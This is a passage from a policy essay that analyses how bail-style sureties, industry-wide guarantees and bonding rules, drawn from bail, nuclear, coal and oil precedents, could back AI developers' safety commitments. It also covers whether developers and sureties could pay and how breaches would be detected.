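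In a recent case from Northern Ireland, a surety did what the rule is meant to encourage. A man on bail ran from the police in Newry, and they lost him. According to Judiciary NI (2024), his sister and surety, Victoria Mackey, contacted his solicitor and offered to help find him and persuade him to give himself up. She may have acted as much for his sake as to protect her money, and courts that prefer relatives as sureties benefit from both motives.

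American judges once took the English view. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (1908) quoted a federal ruling from earlier that year, which held that an accused person's promise to repay his surety was against public policy. The dispute behind that ruling later reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Leary v. United States* (1912). The government had accused a man named Greene of defrauding it, and he had obtained bail on a $40,000 bond. Leary stood surety on the understanding that a trustee would keep some of Greene's railroad stock to cover any loss. Greene did not appear, and the government won a judgment for the money against Leary's estate. It also claimed the stock as the proceeds of fraud.

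Justice Holmes thought the objection to such agreements rested on tradition. The surety's interest in producing the defendant had become "impersonal and wholly pecuniary". The $40,000 measured that interest, so the government had no reason to mind who finally bore the loss. The Court did not decide whether the agreement was valid, but it let the estate argue its claim to the stock. Holmes wrote that New York's decisions upholding similar agreements made good sense.

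Holmes was right that the government receives $40,000 in either case. But whoever bears the loss has the incentive to prevent it, and the accused and the surety have different ways of doing so. Greene could decide to attend, while Leary could only keep an eye on him and have him arrested.

For an AI developer, a ban like the English one would go too far. If the surety paid $8.3 billion and could recover none of it, the developer would keep its $2 billion gain unless the state also collected from it directly. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the surety's ability to restrain the developer. Full repayment would also be a problem, because a surety certain to recover its money would have no financial reason to monitor the developer.

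A statute could divide the loss by letting the surety recover most of what it pays but forbidding repayment of a fixed share. In the example, that share could be as large as $4.3 billion without weakening the developer's incentive, because the developer cannot pay that part anyway. The law would also have to forbid indirect repayment, such as an inflated fee or a discount on the developer's services. Section 9 does this for bail by covering compensation in "money's worth".

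### How sureties treat very large bonds

Commercial sureties protect themselves first with an indemnity, the principal's promise to repay them. For ordinary work, such as guaranteeing that a builder will finish a school, a sound balance sheet and a signed indemnity are often enough. Sureties ask for collateral as the sum grows or the principal's assets become harder to sell.

Donald Trump met this problem after a New York judge ordered him and his co-defendants in February 2024 to pay about $464 million, including interest, in the state's civil fraud case. To stop the state from collecting while they appealed, they needed a bond for the full amount. Trump owned valuable buildings, but his lawyers told the appeals court in March that they had approached about 30 surety companies through four brokers and none would accept property as collateral. The sureties wanted cash or securities they could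 sell quickly, worth about 120% of the bond, or roughly $557 million. Many would not write a single bond above $100 million.

Trump's lawyers were trying to show that the bond was impossible to obtain, so their account needs some caution, but later events support it. The appeals court cut the bond to $175 million, and Knight Specialty Insurance, part of the billionaire Don Hankey's group of companies, provided it in April. Knight's promise was secured by the principal's own money, held in an account containing slightly more than $175 million in cash. The attorney general questioned whether Knight was strong enough to stand behind the bond, and the two sides settled by agreeing that the collateral would stay in cash, under Knight's exclusive control.

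An appeal bond is riskier for a surety than a developer's pledge would be. A court had already ruled against Trump, so his surety would have had to pay if he lost the appeal and did not pay the judgment. A developer's surety would pay only if the developer broke its promise and a court found out, so it might accept less collateral. But much of a developer's wealth would be harder to sell than a Manhattan office building. Its chips lose value quickly, and its shares would fall when the surety needed to sell them.

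If sureties insisted on the terms that Trump's lawyers described, the recognizance would lose its main financial advantage. A developer that put up full collateral would lose the whole sum on breach, so a bond of about $6.7 billion would be enough in the running example. Collateral of 120% would come to about $8 billion. At a 10% cost of capital, tying up that much would cost $800 million a year, plus the surety's fee, compared with $670 million a year for depositing the $6.7 billion with the state. The collateral would also remove the surety's reason to supervise. Once Knight held the cash, it had little to lose if Trump's appeal failed.

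A surety would therefore need some other reason to accept a large risk without collateral, such as a stake in the developer or a legal duty to join a common guarantee. It would also need a way to protect itself.

### Control over the principal

The law of bail gave sureties extensive control over the accused. The classic statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1872 decision in *Taylor v. Taintor*. Connecticut had charged Edward McGuire with grand larceny, and two sureties joined him in a recognizance for $8,000. McGuire went home to New York. New York's governor handed him over to Maine, which wanted him for an earlier burglary, and a Maine court sentenced him to fifteen years. He never appeared in court in Connecticut, and the state sued the sureties for the money.

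The sureties argued that the law had made the defendant's appearance impossible. Justice Swayne replied that they were to blame for letting him leave Connecticut and for not claiming him when New York arrested him. He reasoned that the law treats a person on bail as in the custody of his sureties. They could seize him whenever they liked, pursue him into another state, and break into his house if necessary. Swayne quoted an old English report that sureties "have their principal on a string, and may pull the string whenever they please". Three justices dissented, arguing that a handover under federal law should have released the sureties.

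Swayne justified the sureties' debt by pointing to their power over McGuire, whom they could have kept within reach. By that reasoning, a guarantor with no control over a developer would contribute little besides money.

The case also illustrates the English worry about indemnity. Somebody had given the two sureties $8,000 to cover their risk, and as far as they knew, it did not come from McGuire. The Court held that the money did not change what they owed the state, but the money may explain the "supineness and neglect" to which Swayne attributed their loss.

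English sureties now rely on the police to arrest an accused who is likely to abscond. Under section 7 of the *Bail Act 1976*, a surety can notify a constable in writing that the accused is unlikely to surrender and that the surety therefore wants to be released, and the police can then arrest the accused. Sureties answer only for the accused's attendance, not for further offences, as the High Court held in *R (on the application of Shea) v Winchester Crown Court* (2013), summarised by LCCSA.

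For a developer, the closest match to seizure is cutting off computing power. Training and running a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and a cloud company acting as surety can switch off the ones it rents out. Its contract would have to allow this, or the company would be breaking its own promise to supply them. A shutdown would also interrupt service for customers who use the developer's older models, and it would do little against a developer with its own data centres or several suppliers.

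A narrower power might work better. The cloud company could agree not to host a new model until an independent evaluator has filed the promised report with the court. An investor could hold back the next instalment of funding on the same condition. Both would need to know the release date in advance, because a developer can put a finished model online within hours.

A legislature could also adapt section 7 to let any surety notify the regulator that it expects a breach. The notice would suspend the developer's permission to release new models until the developer found another surety or proved that it had run the tests. A bank or an insurer could use this power without owning any chips. The surety should remain liable for breaches that had already happened. Otherwise, a surety that discovered a breach would immediately send the notice to escape the debt.

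Sureties who have no workable way to withdraw can remain liable for a principal they no longer influence. In the High Court of Justice's *Choudhry & Anor v Birmingham Crown Court & Anor* (2007), a Mr Chohan, who faced fraud charges, had to provide six sureties for a total of £600,000. His business partner Mr Hanson, along with Mrs Hanson, pledged £80,000 each in 2003. The Hansons began asking to be released in the summer of 2004. They later explained that the case was more serious than they had understood and that they had lost touch with Chohan. In May 2005 the court replied that it could not find the file. Chohan fled midway through his trial in April 2006, and a judge ordered each of the Hansons to pay £53,300. When they challenged the order, Mr Justice Gibbs rejected the argument that adjournments and separate trials had ended their obligation.

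Changes to the promise cause the opposite problem. In *Reese v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court described sureties as a defendant's "jailers of his own choosing", but held them only to the precise terms they had accepted. If the state and the accused alter those terms without the surety's consent, the surety may be released from the pledge. AI tests go out of date within months, so a regulator and a developer would often want to replace them. The parties would have to specify in the pledge which future changes the surety accepts.

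### Surety companies, suppliers and parents

A good surety would be independent of the developer, know what the developer is doing, have leverage over it and be able to pay. None of the obvious candidates has all four qualities.

| Candidate | Independence | Information | Leverage | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surety company or insurer | Strong | Weak unless the contract grants access | Can refuse, reprice or withdraw | Small for AI risks so far |
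| Cloud supplier or investor | Weak, since it profits from releases | Partial | Strong | Large for the biggest companies |
| Parent company | None | Nearly complete | Complete | Often large |
| Rival developers acting jointly | Mixed | Expert, but secrecy limits it | Whatever the joint agreement provides | Large in good times |

Surety companies and insurers do not profit when a developer releases early, and supervising customers is part of their business. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, writes that they can set premiums by risk, inspect the customer, make cover conditional on safety standards and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. He also describes cases where insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Unlike a surety with an indemnity, an insurer normally has no right to recover what it pays on a claim from its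 customer, so it has more of its own money at stake and the customer has less.

The insurers' main weakness is a lack of information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that insurers cannot see which models their business customers use, how the customers govern those models or whether the safeguards they describe exist. More than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026. Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, yet never developed the means to verify customers' practices that would have let insurers discipline them instead of just pricing the risk.

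Those difficulties come mostly from insuring thousands of businesses that use AI in different ways. A surety for frontier developers would have only a handful of principals, each making one defined promise, so it could negotiate access to test results and hire specialists to read them. The amount of coverage is a harder obstacle, because the specialist AI policies that CSIS describes cover at most $50 million per customer.

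Cloud suppliers have the leverage that insurers lack. The largest are also investors. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power, while Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A supplier can see how much computing power a customer uses. This may reveal that a large training run is under way, but not whether the developer tested the resulting model properly.

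These companies also gain from an early release, although a large enough guarantee could outweigh that. Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of the developer in the example and agrees to cover whatever the developer cannot pay. Its share of the $2 billion gain is $400 million. As surety, its expected loss from the breach is about $1.3 billion, and the developer's own payment reduces the value of its stake by another $240 million on average. It should therefore want the developer to run the test. It is less certain to enforce this, because cutting off one of its biggest customers could cost it more than the forfeiture. The developer knows this too and may not believe a threat to cut it off.

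A parent company has the best information about the developer and complete control over it, as Alphabet has with Google DeepMind. It is hardly a third party, because it receives the whole gain from a breach, but its guarantee could still deter one. If the parent must pay the full $8.3 billion, the group's expected loss is about $2.5 billion, which exceeds the $2 billion gain. The guarantee changes behaviour because the parent that bears this loss also runs the developer and can order the test. It would also stop a rich group from placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Anthropic and OpenAI have no richer parent that could give such a guarantee.

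### Rival developers and the nuclear model

Rival developers understand one another's work better than any insurer does. American nuclear operators already show how companies in one industry can jointly guarantee one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator has to help pay for a serious accident at any other operator's reactor.

The money comes in two layers. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage is greater, every operator, whether or not it did anything wrong, pays a retrospective premium, which is one charged only after the accident. The statute, in the text on OpenJurist, defers the charge until liability to the public "exceeds or appears likely to exceed" the first layer.

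NRC (2023) set the current maximum premium at $158,026,000 per reactor, with at most $24,714,000 due in any one year, so paying in full would take more than six years. The regulator must adjust these sums for inflation at least every five years. With 95 reactors in the pool, the second layer comes to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the premium to $165.9 million per reactor and the total for one accident, including the first layer, to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

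Operators do not pay the retrospective premium in advance, so it is a large unfunded pledge. However, the NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums* requires each operator to provide new evidence every year that it could pay. An operator can provide a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan facility or government securities in escrow. It can also submit certified accounts showing that it has enough cash in reserve or could generate enough within three months. If an operator still does not pay, the NRC pays for it and then recovers the money from the operator, under the rule in FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*.

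The sums give operators a reason to care about one another's safety. A mistake at a plant it has never managed could make Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, owe its full share of the second layer. Constellation puts that share at about $3.5 billion in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect every American plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear policy, credits Price-Anderson for this, saying the operators realised after the accident that they were in effect insuring each other. He adds that a plant that refused INPO's inspections would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This gives the inspectors leverage, because a plant needs insurance to keep its licence.

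The premiums are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The scheme had been in force for less than two years when the accident happened, and an operator then risked at most $5 million per reactor. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, which was well within the first layer, so the operators paid no retrospective premiums. The operators had a larger common interest in public opinion, because another accident at any plant might have led the government to close plants across the country. Price-Anderson probably helped to keep the inspections going as the sums at risk grew, but it is weak evidence that a joint debt alone will make competitors supervise each other.

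Suppose five AI developers guaranteed one another's pledges. If one of them forfeited $8.3 billion and could pay only $4 billion, the other four would owe nearly $1.1 billion each. At a 30% chance of forfeiture, a breach would cost each of them about $320 million on average, which would pay for a lot of inspection. Each would prefer that the others pay for inspection, which is a reason to assign it to a common body like INPO and make membership a condition of releasing frontier models.

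AI developers would find it harder to work together than nuclear operators do. Most electricity companies lose little by showing the operator of a distant plant how they run a reactor, whereas an AI developer's test results can reveal what its next product will do. Developers might accuse a competitor of a breach to delay its release, or might agree among themselves on an easy test. Competition authorities would want to examine any agreement that let rivals delay each other's products. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy could reduce these problems if the developers did not control their appointment. The guarantee would be weakest in a crash that hurt the whole industry, when all five developers might be short of money at once.

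A nuclear accident is also hard to hide, while a skipped safety test may leave no visible trace. A surety wants to prevent a breach, but once one has happened, it owes money only if the state finds out, so it has the same reason as the developer to keep quiet. Five rivals with a joint debt would all gain from silence. A statute could reduce this temptation by cutting the debt of a surety that reports a breach before the state discovers it, and by making a surety that conceals one pay more than its original share.

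## Whether the developer and the surety could pay

An unfunded pledge is worth only what the debtor can pay when a court declares it forfeit. The best evidence on whether AI developers' pledges might be paid comes from the coal and oil industries. American coal companies gave billions of dollars' worth of unfunded pledges, and three of the largest companies then went bankrupt within nine months of one another. In Texas, oil producers had to find a surety to back them.

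### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine. Each company must also give the regulator a financial guarantee large enough to pay for the work if the company does not do it. Most companies buy a surety bond or hand over collateral. The law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, without collateral or a third party behind it.

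*Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the rules for self-bonds. A company needed a history of solvency and continuous operation, as well as one of the following: a credit rating of "A" or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country. When the federal mining regulator wrote these rules in 1983, it believed that some coal companies were so financially sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt, and it wanted tests that states could apply without hiring financial experts.

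Demand for coal then fell. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $2.4 billion in self-bonds for all coal companies then in bankruptcy, out of $3.86 billion nationwide. Joe Pizarchik, the head of the federal regulator, said, "There is no money behind that promise", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016).

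Wyoming held a $411 million self-bond from Alpha, a coal company. In 2015 the state found that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to provide another guarantee. A healthy coal company would have paid a surety 1% to 2% of that sum a year. But a lawyer for the sureties' trade association warned in *Alpha Natural Facing Big Insurance Buy for Abandoned Mines Shortfall* (Insurance Journal, 2015) that a struggling company might have to put up a large share of the bond as collateral. Alpha went bankrupt without replacing the self-bond.

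Wyoming could have stopped Alpha from mining, but that would have cut off the revenue Alpha needed to restore the land. The state let Alpha keep mining without a valid guarantee and agreed not to enforce the order during the bankruptcy. In return, Wyoming got a claim for $61 million, 15% of the sum Alpha had pledged. The claim would rank ahead of other creditors' claims if Alpha went into liquidation.

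Wyoming never had to rely on that claim. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. According to the Interior Department, by October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Self-bonds nationwide had fallen to about $1.2 billion.

The states avoided a large loss because the companies reorganised and needed permits to keep mining. A company in liquidation has no use for a permit. A state that controlled the release of AI models would have the same leverage over a developer only while the developer expected to survive.

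GAO also found that regulators had struggled to predict financial trouble, partly because company accounts describe the past. A state checked the subsidiary that applied, but a parent in difficulty could drain that subsidiary's assets. States often did not know what a company had pledged elsewhere, so they could not apply the 25% limit properly. The same problems could arise with AI developers if California, New York and Illinois each took a pledge against the same assets.

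GAO advised Congress to abolish self-bonds for coal. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had already abolished them in 2001 for mines producing metals such as gold and copper. It reasoned that any company sound enough to guarantee itself should have little trouble finding another guarantee. Congress has not taken GAO's advice, and in 2017 the Interior Department withdrew its recommendation that states stop accepting new self-bonds. Wyoming's latest proposal to amend its coal rules, in the Federal Register's *Wyoming Regulatory Program* (2026), does not mention self-bonding. It would make it easier to lower a required bond as the remaining work shrinks.

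### A surety too important to call on

Surety bonds accounted for 76% of the guarantees that coal regulators held in 2017. They carry less risk than self-bonds, but they still fail when the surety does. Alabama had collected only $127,000 by May 2017 on $760,000 of bonds from a surety that collapsed, and Alaska had recovered nothing on a $150,000 bond. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that when a Nebraska court put Amwest Surety into liquidation in 2001, West Virginia's mining companies had only weeks to replace their Amwest bonds before they were cancelled.

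West Virginia later came to depend heavily on a single surety. *Exposed* (2020), an investigation by the environmental news site DeSmog, found that large insurers were leaving the coal business and a few smaller ones were taking on more risk than they could bear. One of these, Indemnity National, had written about two-thirds of West Virginia's mine surety bonds.

In March 2020 ERP Environmental Fund, a mining company with about 100 permits in West Virginia, ran out of money. The state could have revoked the permits and claimed on the bonds, but it asked a court to appoint a receiver to look after the mines instead. It told the court that forfeiting the bonds could bankrupt Indemnity National, ERP's main surety, and overwhelm the state fund that pays for whatever bonds do not cover. The legislature has since provided for a mutual insurer to write mine bonds. In West Virginia Code's *Mining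 Mutual Insurance Company*, it acknowledged that trouble among coal companies or their sureties could strain the fund.

ERP's surety was still solvent, but the state did not dare to make it pay. A government would be in the same position if a single guarantor backed all the leading AI developers. The first forfeiture might leave every other developer's pledge without a guarantee, so officials would have a strong reason to overlook the breach.

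### Texas oil producers who had to find a surety

Texas has thousands of small oil and gas producers, which must plug their wells when production ends to protect groundwater. Many once escaped this cost by going out of business. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that in 2001 and 2002 the state regulator imposed about $5.2 million in penalties for breaking oil and gas rules and collected about $1.7 million, so s in the deterrence condition was about a third. The most common reason for non-payment was that the company had closed and had no assets.

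Texas had introduced a bond requirement in 1991, but companies with a clean record could pay a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year instead, and most did. A law passed in June 2001 ended that option. A company with up to ten wells could now post a $25,000 bond, while the largest operators needed $250,000. About 97% of bonded companies bought their bond from a surety instead of depositing their own assets. Sureties charged companies they trusted up to 2.5% a year, or $625 on a $25,000 bond. They could charge a risky company 15%, or $3,750, and might require collateral as well.

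The rule applied to each company from its first annual licence renewal after the end of February 2002. Renewal dates depended on when a company had first applied for a licence, which was unrelated to how careful or solvent it was. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare similar companies that renewed just before and just after the rule began.

| Measure | Before the rule | As the rule took effect |
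|---|---|---|
| All companies leaving the industry in a year | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Smallest fifth of companies leaving | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies leaving | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells that departing companies left unplugged, per month | About 16 | About 3 |

The figures come from Boomhower's online appendix. The last row compares company exits before and after March 2003, by which time the rule applied to every company. After adjustment for oil prices and the time of year, the bond raised the exit rate by five to seven percentage points. Among the smallest 80% of companies, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter and well blowouts by more than two-thirds. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones.

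The evidence on exit is the strongest because the timing was close to random. The environmental results rely mostly on comparing the years before and after the rule, so something else might have contributed. Boomhower checked the results against Louisiana, which had no such change at the time. The effect on exit was about the same and blowouts fell by less, 51%, although the Louisiana data were thin.

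These bonds were far too small to pay for the damage, covering only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). They probably worked because every company had to satisfy a surety each year, and the riskiest companies could not do so cheaply. This supports the idea that sureties can screen out careless companies by refusing to back them, even if they never supervise anyone. It also suggests that a surety adds little where the principal can already pay, since the largest producers hardly reacted.

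Companies can still pass their obligations to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells often go to lower-revenue companies, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A pledge that binds a developer's successors should therefore also bind anyone who acquires a model from the developer.

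A bond fixed in dollars can become too small if the government doesn't raise it, as happened with federal oil and gas bonds. The minimum bond for all of a company's federal oil and gas leases in one state was $25,000 from 1951 until 2024. By 2019 the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well, against clean-up costs of about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog. The Biden administration raised the statewide minimum to $500,000 in 2024. World Oil's *DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal* (2026) reports that the Interior Department proposed returning it to $25,000 in June 2026. The government accepted small operators' complaint that the surety market had not made the higher sum affordable, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the federal government's advocate for small businesses. An AI pledge fixed in dollars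 could become too small much sooner, because the gain from an early release can grow many times over in a few years.

### What AI developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 whether each leading developer could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. A developer that passes his test could also pay the $8.3 billion pledge in the running example.

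Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could easily pay. Its net assets and yearly revenue are each in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and its 2024 profit was about $100 billion, or about $8.3 billion a month. But these resources count only if Alphabet itself is liable for the pledge.

Trout thought it plausible that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt the start-ups, Anthropic included, although he considered Anthropic the most likely to raise the money. His figures, from mid-2025, put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year and its value at about $60 billion, and they are now badly out of date. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press's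 *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the sale at about $81 billion and the company's value at the end of the day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

Market value is a poor guide to what a state could collect. It is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and those shares belong to investors who do not owe the company's debts. Anthropic could turn some of that value into cash by issuing new shares. At the first day's closing price, selling less than 0.5% of the company would raise $8.3 billion. After a 90% fall in the share price, it would have to sell almost 5% to raise the same amount, if it could find buyers. Even without a safety scandal, its shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December.

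Cash is a better guide to whether Anthropic could pay. If all of the $81 billion went to Anthropic and none to earlier investors selling their shares, it would cover the pledge almost ten times. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which is small relative to its revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge that used no cash.

The larger concern is that Anthropic has committed to roughly $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing, which is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments fall due over time and revenue has been growing fast, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic is insolvent. But if growth stopped, its suppliers would have claims on cash that now looks available for a penalty. I think Anthropic could pay $8.3 billion today, but nobody can say with confidence that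 it could in three years.

OpenAI is harder to judge because most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports and its executives' remarks. Trout could not decide whether OpenAI would survive a $20 billion liability. It had lost about $5 billion in 2024, and investors might either put in more money or rush to get out. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI then expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in February 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) suggests that its revenue may not keep pace with those commitments. OpenAI could probably pay an $8.3 billion forfeiture as long as investors remain willing to fund it.

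A start-up's other assets would fetch little in a forced sale. Much of its value lies in its software and the knowledge of its staff, who can leave for a rival because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Under a limit like the one on coal companies' pledges, a developer would need about $33 billion in tangible net worth to pledge $8.3 billion. For a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, just large enough to fall under the state laws, that pledge would equal more than sixteen years of revenue, which is another reason to vary the sum between developers.

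Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem. He suspects that Altman or Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. A confident founder can dismiss the risk of an accident. Forfeiture is harder to dismiss if the founder expects someone to notice a broken promise, because it follows from the developer's own decision to break it.

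### How much risk insurers and sureties will take

OpenAI had obtained insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that Dey summarised for Reuters in October 2025. Another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's possible losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. Even $300 million would be less than 4% of an $8.3 billion pledge.

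Insurers hesitate to cover AI risks because they have little data on AI losses and fear very large ones, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). Trout adds that a large company's cover usually consists of many layers, each from a different insurer and often worth only $5 million to $15 million. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include some of the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

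A surety would face a simpler risk than an insurer, but the sum would still be very large for the surety market. All the surety bonds held by American coal regulators in 2017 came to $7.8 billion, less than the $8.3 billion that a single developer would pledge in the example. Under the US Treasury's rules for sureties on federal bonds, a company generally cannot keep more than 10% of its capital and surplus at risk on one bond. If a state applied the same limit, the developer's sureties would need combined capital and surplus of at least $83 billion.

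American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, so a large group of them could back one such pledge if they were willing. Five pledges of this size would need $415 billion in capital if no surety's capital counted toward more than one. The Treasury's limit also applies to each bond separately, so it would not stop one surety from concentrating on pledges from the same industry, as Indemnity National did with coal.

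OpenAI has considered setting investors' money aside in a captive, an insurance company owned by the customer it insures. A captive would keep the money from being spent on chips, but it would also turn part of the unfunded pledge into a deposit. It would not add a second party with something to lose, because the money would still be OpenAI's.

### Where a penalty ranks in bankruptcy

If a developer went into liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, its creditors would generally share its assets in this order:

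1. Secured creditors, from the assets pledged to them.
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, and certain wages and taxes.
3. Ordinary unsecured creditors, including suppliers, unsecured lenders and people with claims for damages.
4. Fines, penalties and forfeitures, to the extent that they do not compensate for an actual financial loss.
5. Interest on unsecured claims, and then shareholders.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets. It owes $10 billion to secured lenders, $1 billion in bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes, and $40 billion to ordinary creditors. The ordinary creditors share the remaining $19 billion and receive 47.5 cents on the dollar. The state ranks behind them and receives nothing on its $8.3 billion forfeiture. If it ranked equally with them, it would receive about $3.3 billion.

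In *Clark v. Barnard*, Rhode Island collected a full $100,000 without proving any loss because the sum was a statutory penalty, but labelling an AI pledge a penalty would put it near the back of the queue in a liquidation. A lien over the developer's data centres would not solve this, because a Chapter 7 trustee can cancel a lien that secures such a penalty. Texas law gives the state a claim ahead of secured lenders for some oilfield clean-up costs, but those are real expenses, while a skipped test may cost the state nothing. A legislature could separate out the part of the pledge that pays for an investigation and emergency testing, which would be more likely to count as compensation.

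A developer might instead reorganise under Chapter 11 and stay in business. The order in which creditors are paid in a liquidation does not apply directly there, so the state might receive the same share as other unsecured creditors. But its bargaining position would be weak, because a creditor who rejects the plan is guaranteed only what it would have received in liquidation. In either kind of bankruptcy, a court could usually still decide that the developer had broken its promise, but the state could not collect outside the bankruptcy.

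The low ranking makes sense because a penalty that ranked equally with the claims of people injured by a model would reduce their compensation. But lenders who know they will be paid before the state have little reason to ask whether the developer ran its tests. If the forfeiture ranked ahead of their loans, they would probably require the tests in their loan agreements.

A surety's promise is most valuable in these cases, because the surety owes the state from its own assets and normally has to pay even when the developer is bankrupt. Since the surety would have suffered a real loss by paying, its claim against the developer for repayment would probably rank with those of ordinary creditors, ahead of the state's original claim.

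### When everyone is short of money at once

A surety protects the state only if it can pay when the developer cannot. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of failing and its surety has a 5% chance. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.5%. If the surety fails only when the developer does, the chance is 5%, ten times as high. Banks call it wrong-way risk when a guarantor is most likely to fail when someone needs the guarantee.

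The risk that the developer and the surety will get into financial trouble together is high when the surety is also the developer's investor or supplier. Computing and infrastructure companies expect to receive most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments. If a developer collapsed, a cloud company that had guaranteed its pledge could lose one of its largest customers, the value of its shares in the developer and the amount of the guarantee within a few weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could still pay $8.3 billion, but a smaller cloud company that had borrowed heavily to buy chips for one or two developers might not be able to.

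Breach and financial trouble are also likely to occur together. A developer running out of cash has more reason to rush out a model and less to lose if it is caught. A serious breach could itself cause financial trouble if the news drove off customers and investors, or if a regulator blocked new releases just as the forfeiture fell due.

A downturn in the AI industry could weaken a developer and its surety together. Coal regulators faced a similar problem when falling demand weakened many mining companies and their sureties. A state could reduce this risk by limiting how much of the industry's pledges any one surety may guarantee and by requiring part of each guarantee to come from outside the AI industry. Before accepting a supplier or investor as surety, the state should check whether that company could pay if its contracts with the developer and its shares in the developer were worthless.

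## Who detects a breach and who declares it

A court can see that a defendant has missed a hearing, but it needs someone to report and prove bad behaviour. AI developers' safety commitments range from those a court clerk could check to those where experts with access to the developer's private data still disagree about whether the developer complied. The state's chance of collecting a pledge therefore depends heavily on which commitment the pledge secures.

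### What outsiders can check

The table runs roughly from the easiest commitment to enforce to the hardest.

| Commitment | Evidence of a breach | Who has it first | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a set date | The document is missing | Anyone | Whether a thin draft counts |
| Run a named test before release | No signed report on the released model | The evaluator | Whether the report covers the right model |
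| Report an incident in time | Records of the incident and of when staff learned of it | The developer, sometimes a victim | Whether the incident was serious enough |
| Protect model weights from theft | A failed security inspection, or a theft | The developer or the thief | Whether the protection was good enough |
| Pause training | Records of computing use | The developer and its cloud supplier | Whether the duty to pause had begun |
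| Keep risk below a threshold | Test results and expert judgement | The developer | What the results mean |

Even a simple commitment to publish a document by a deadline needs careful wording. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, counts the framework as six months late. Unless the promise had listed what the document must contain, xAI could have answered that the draft met the deadline.

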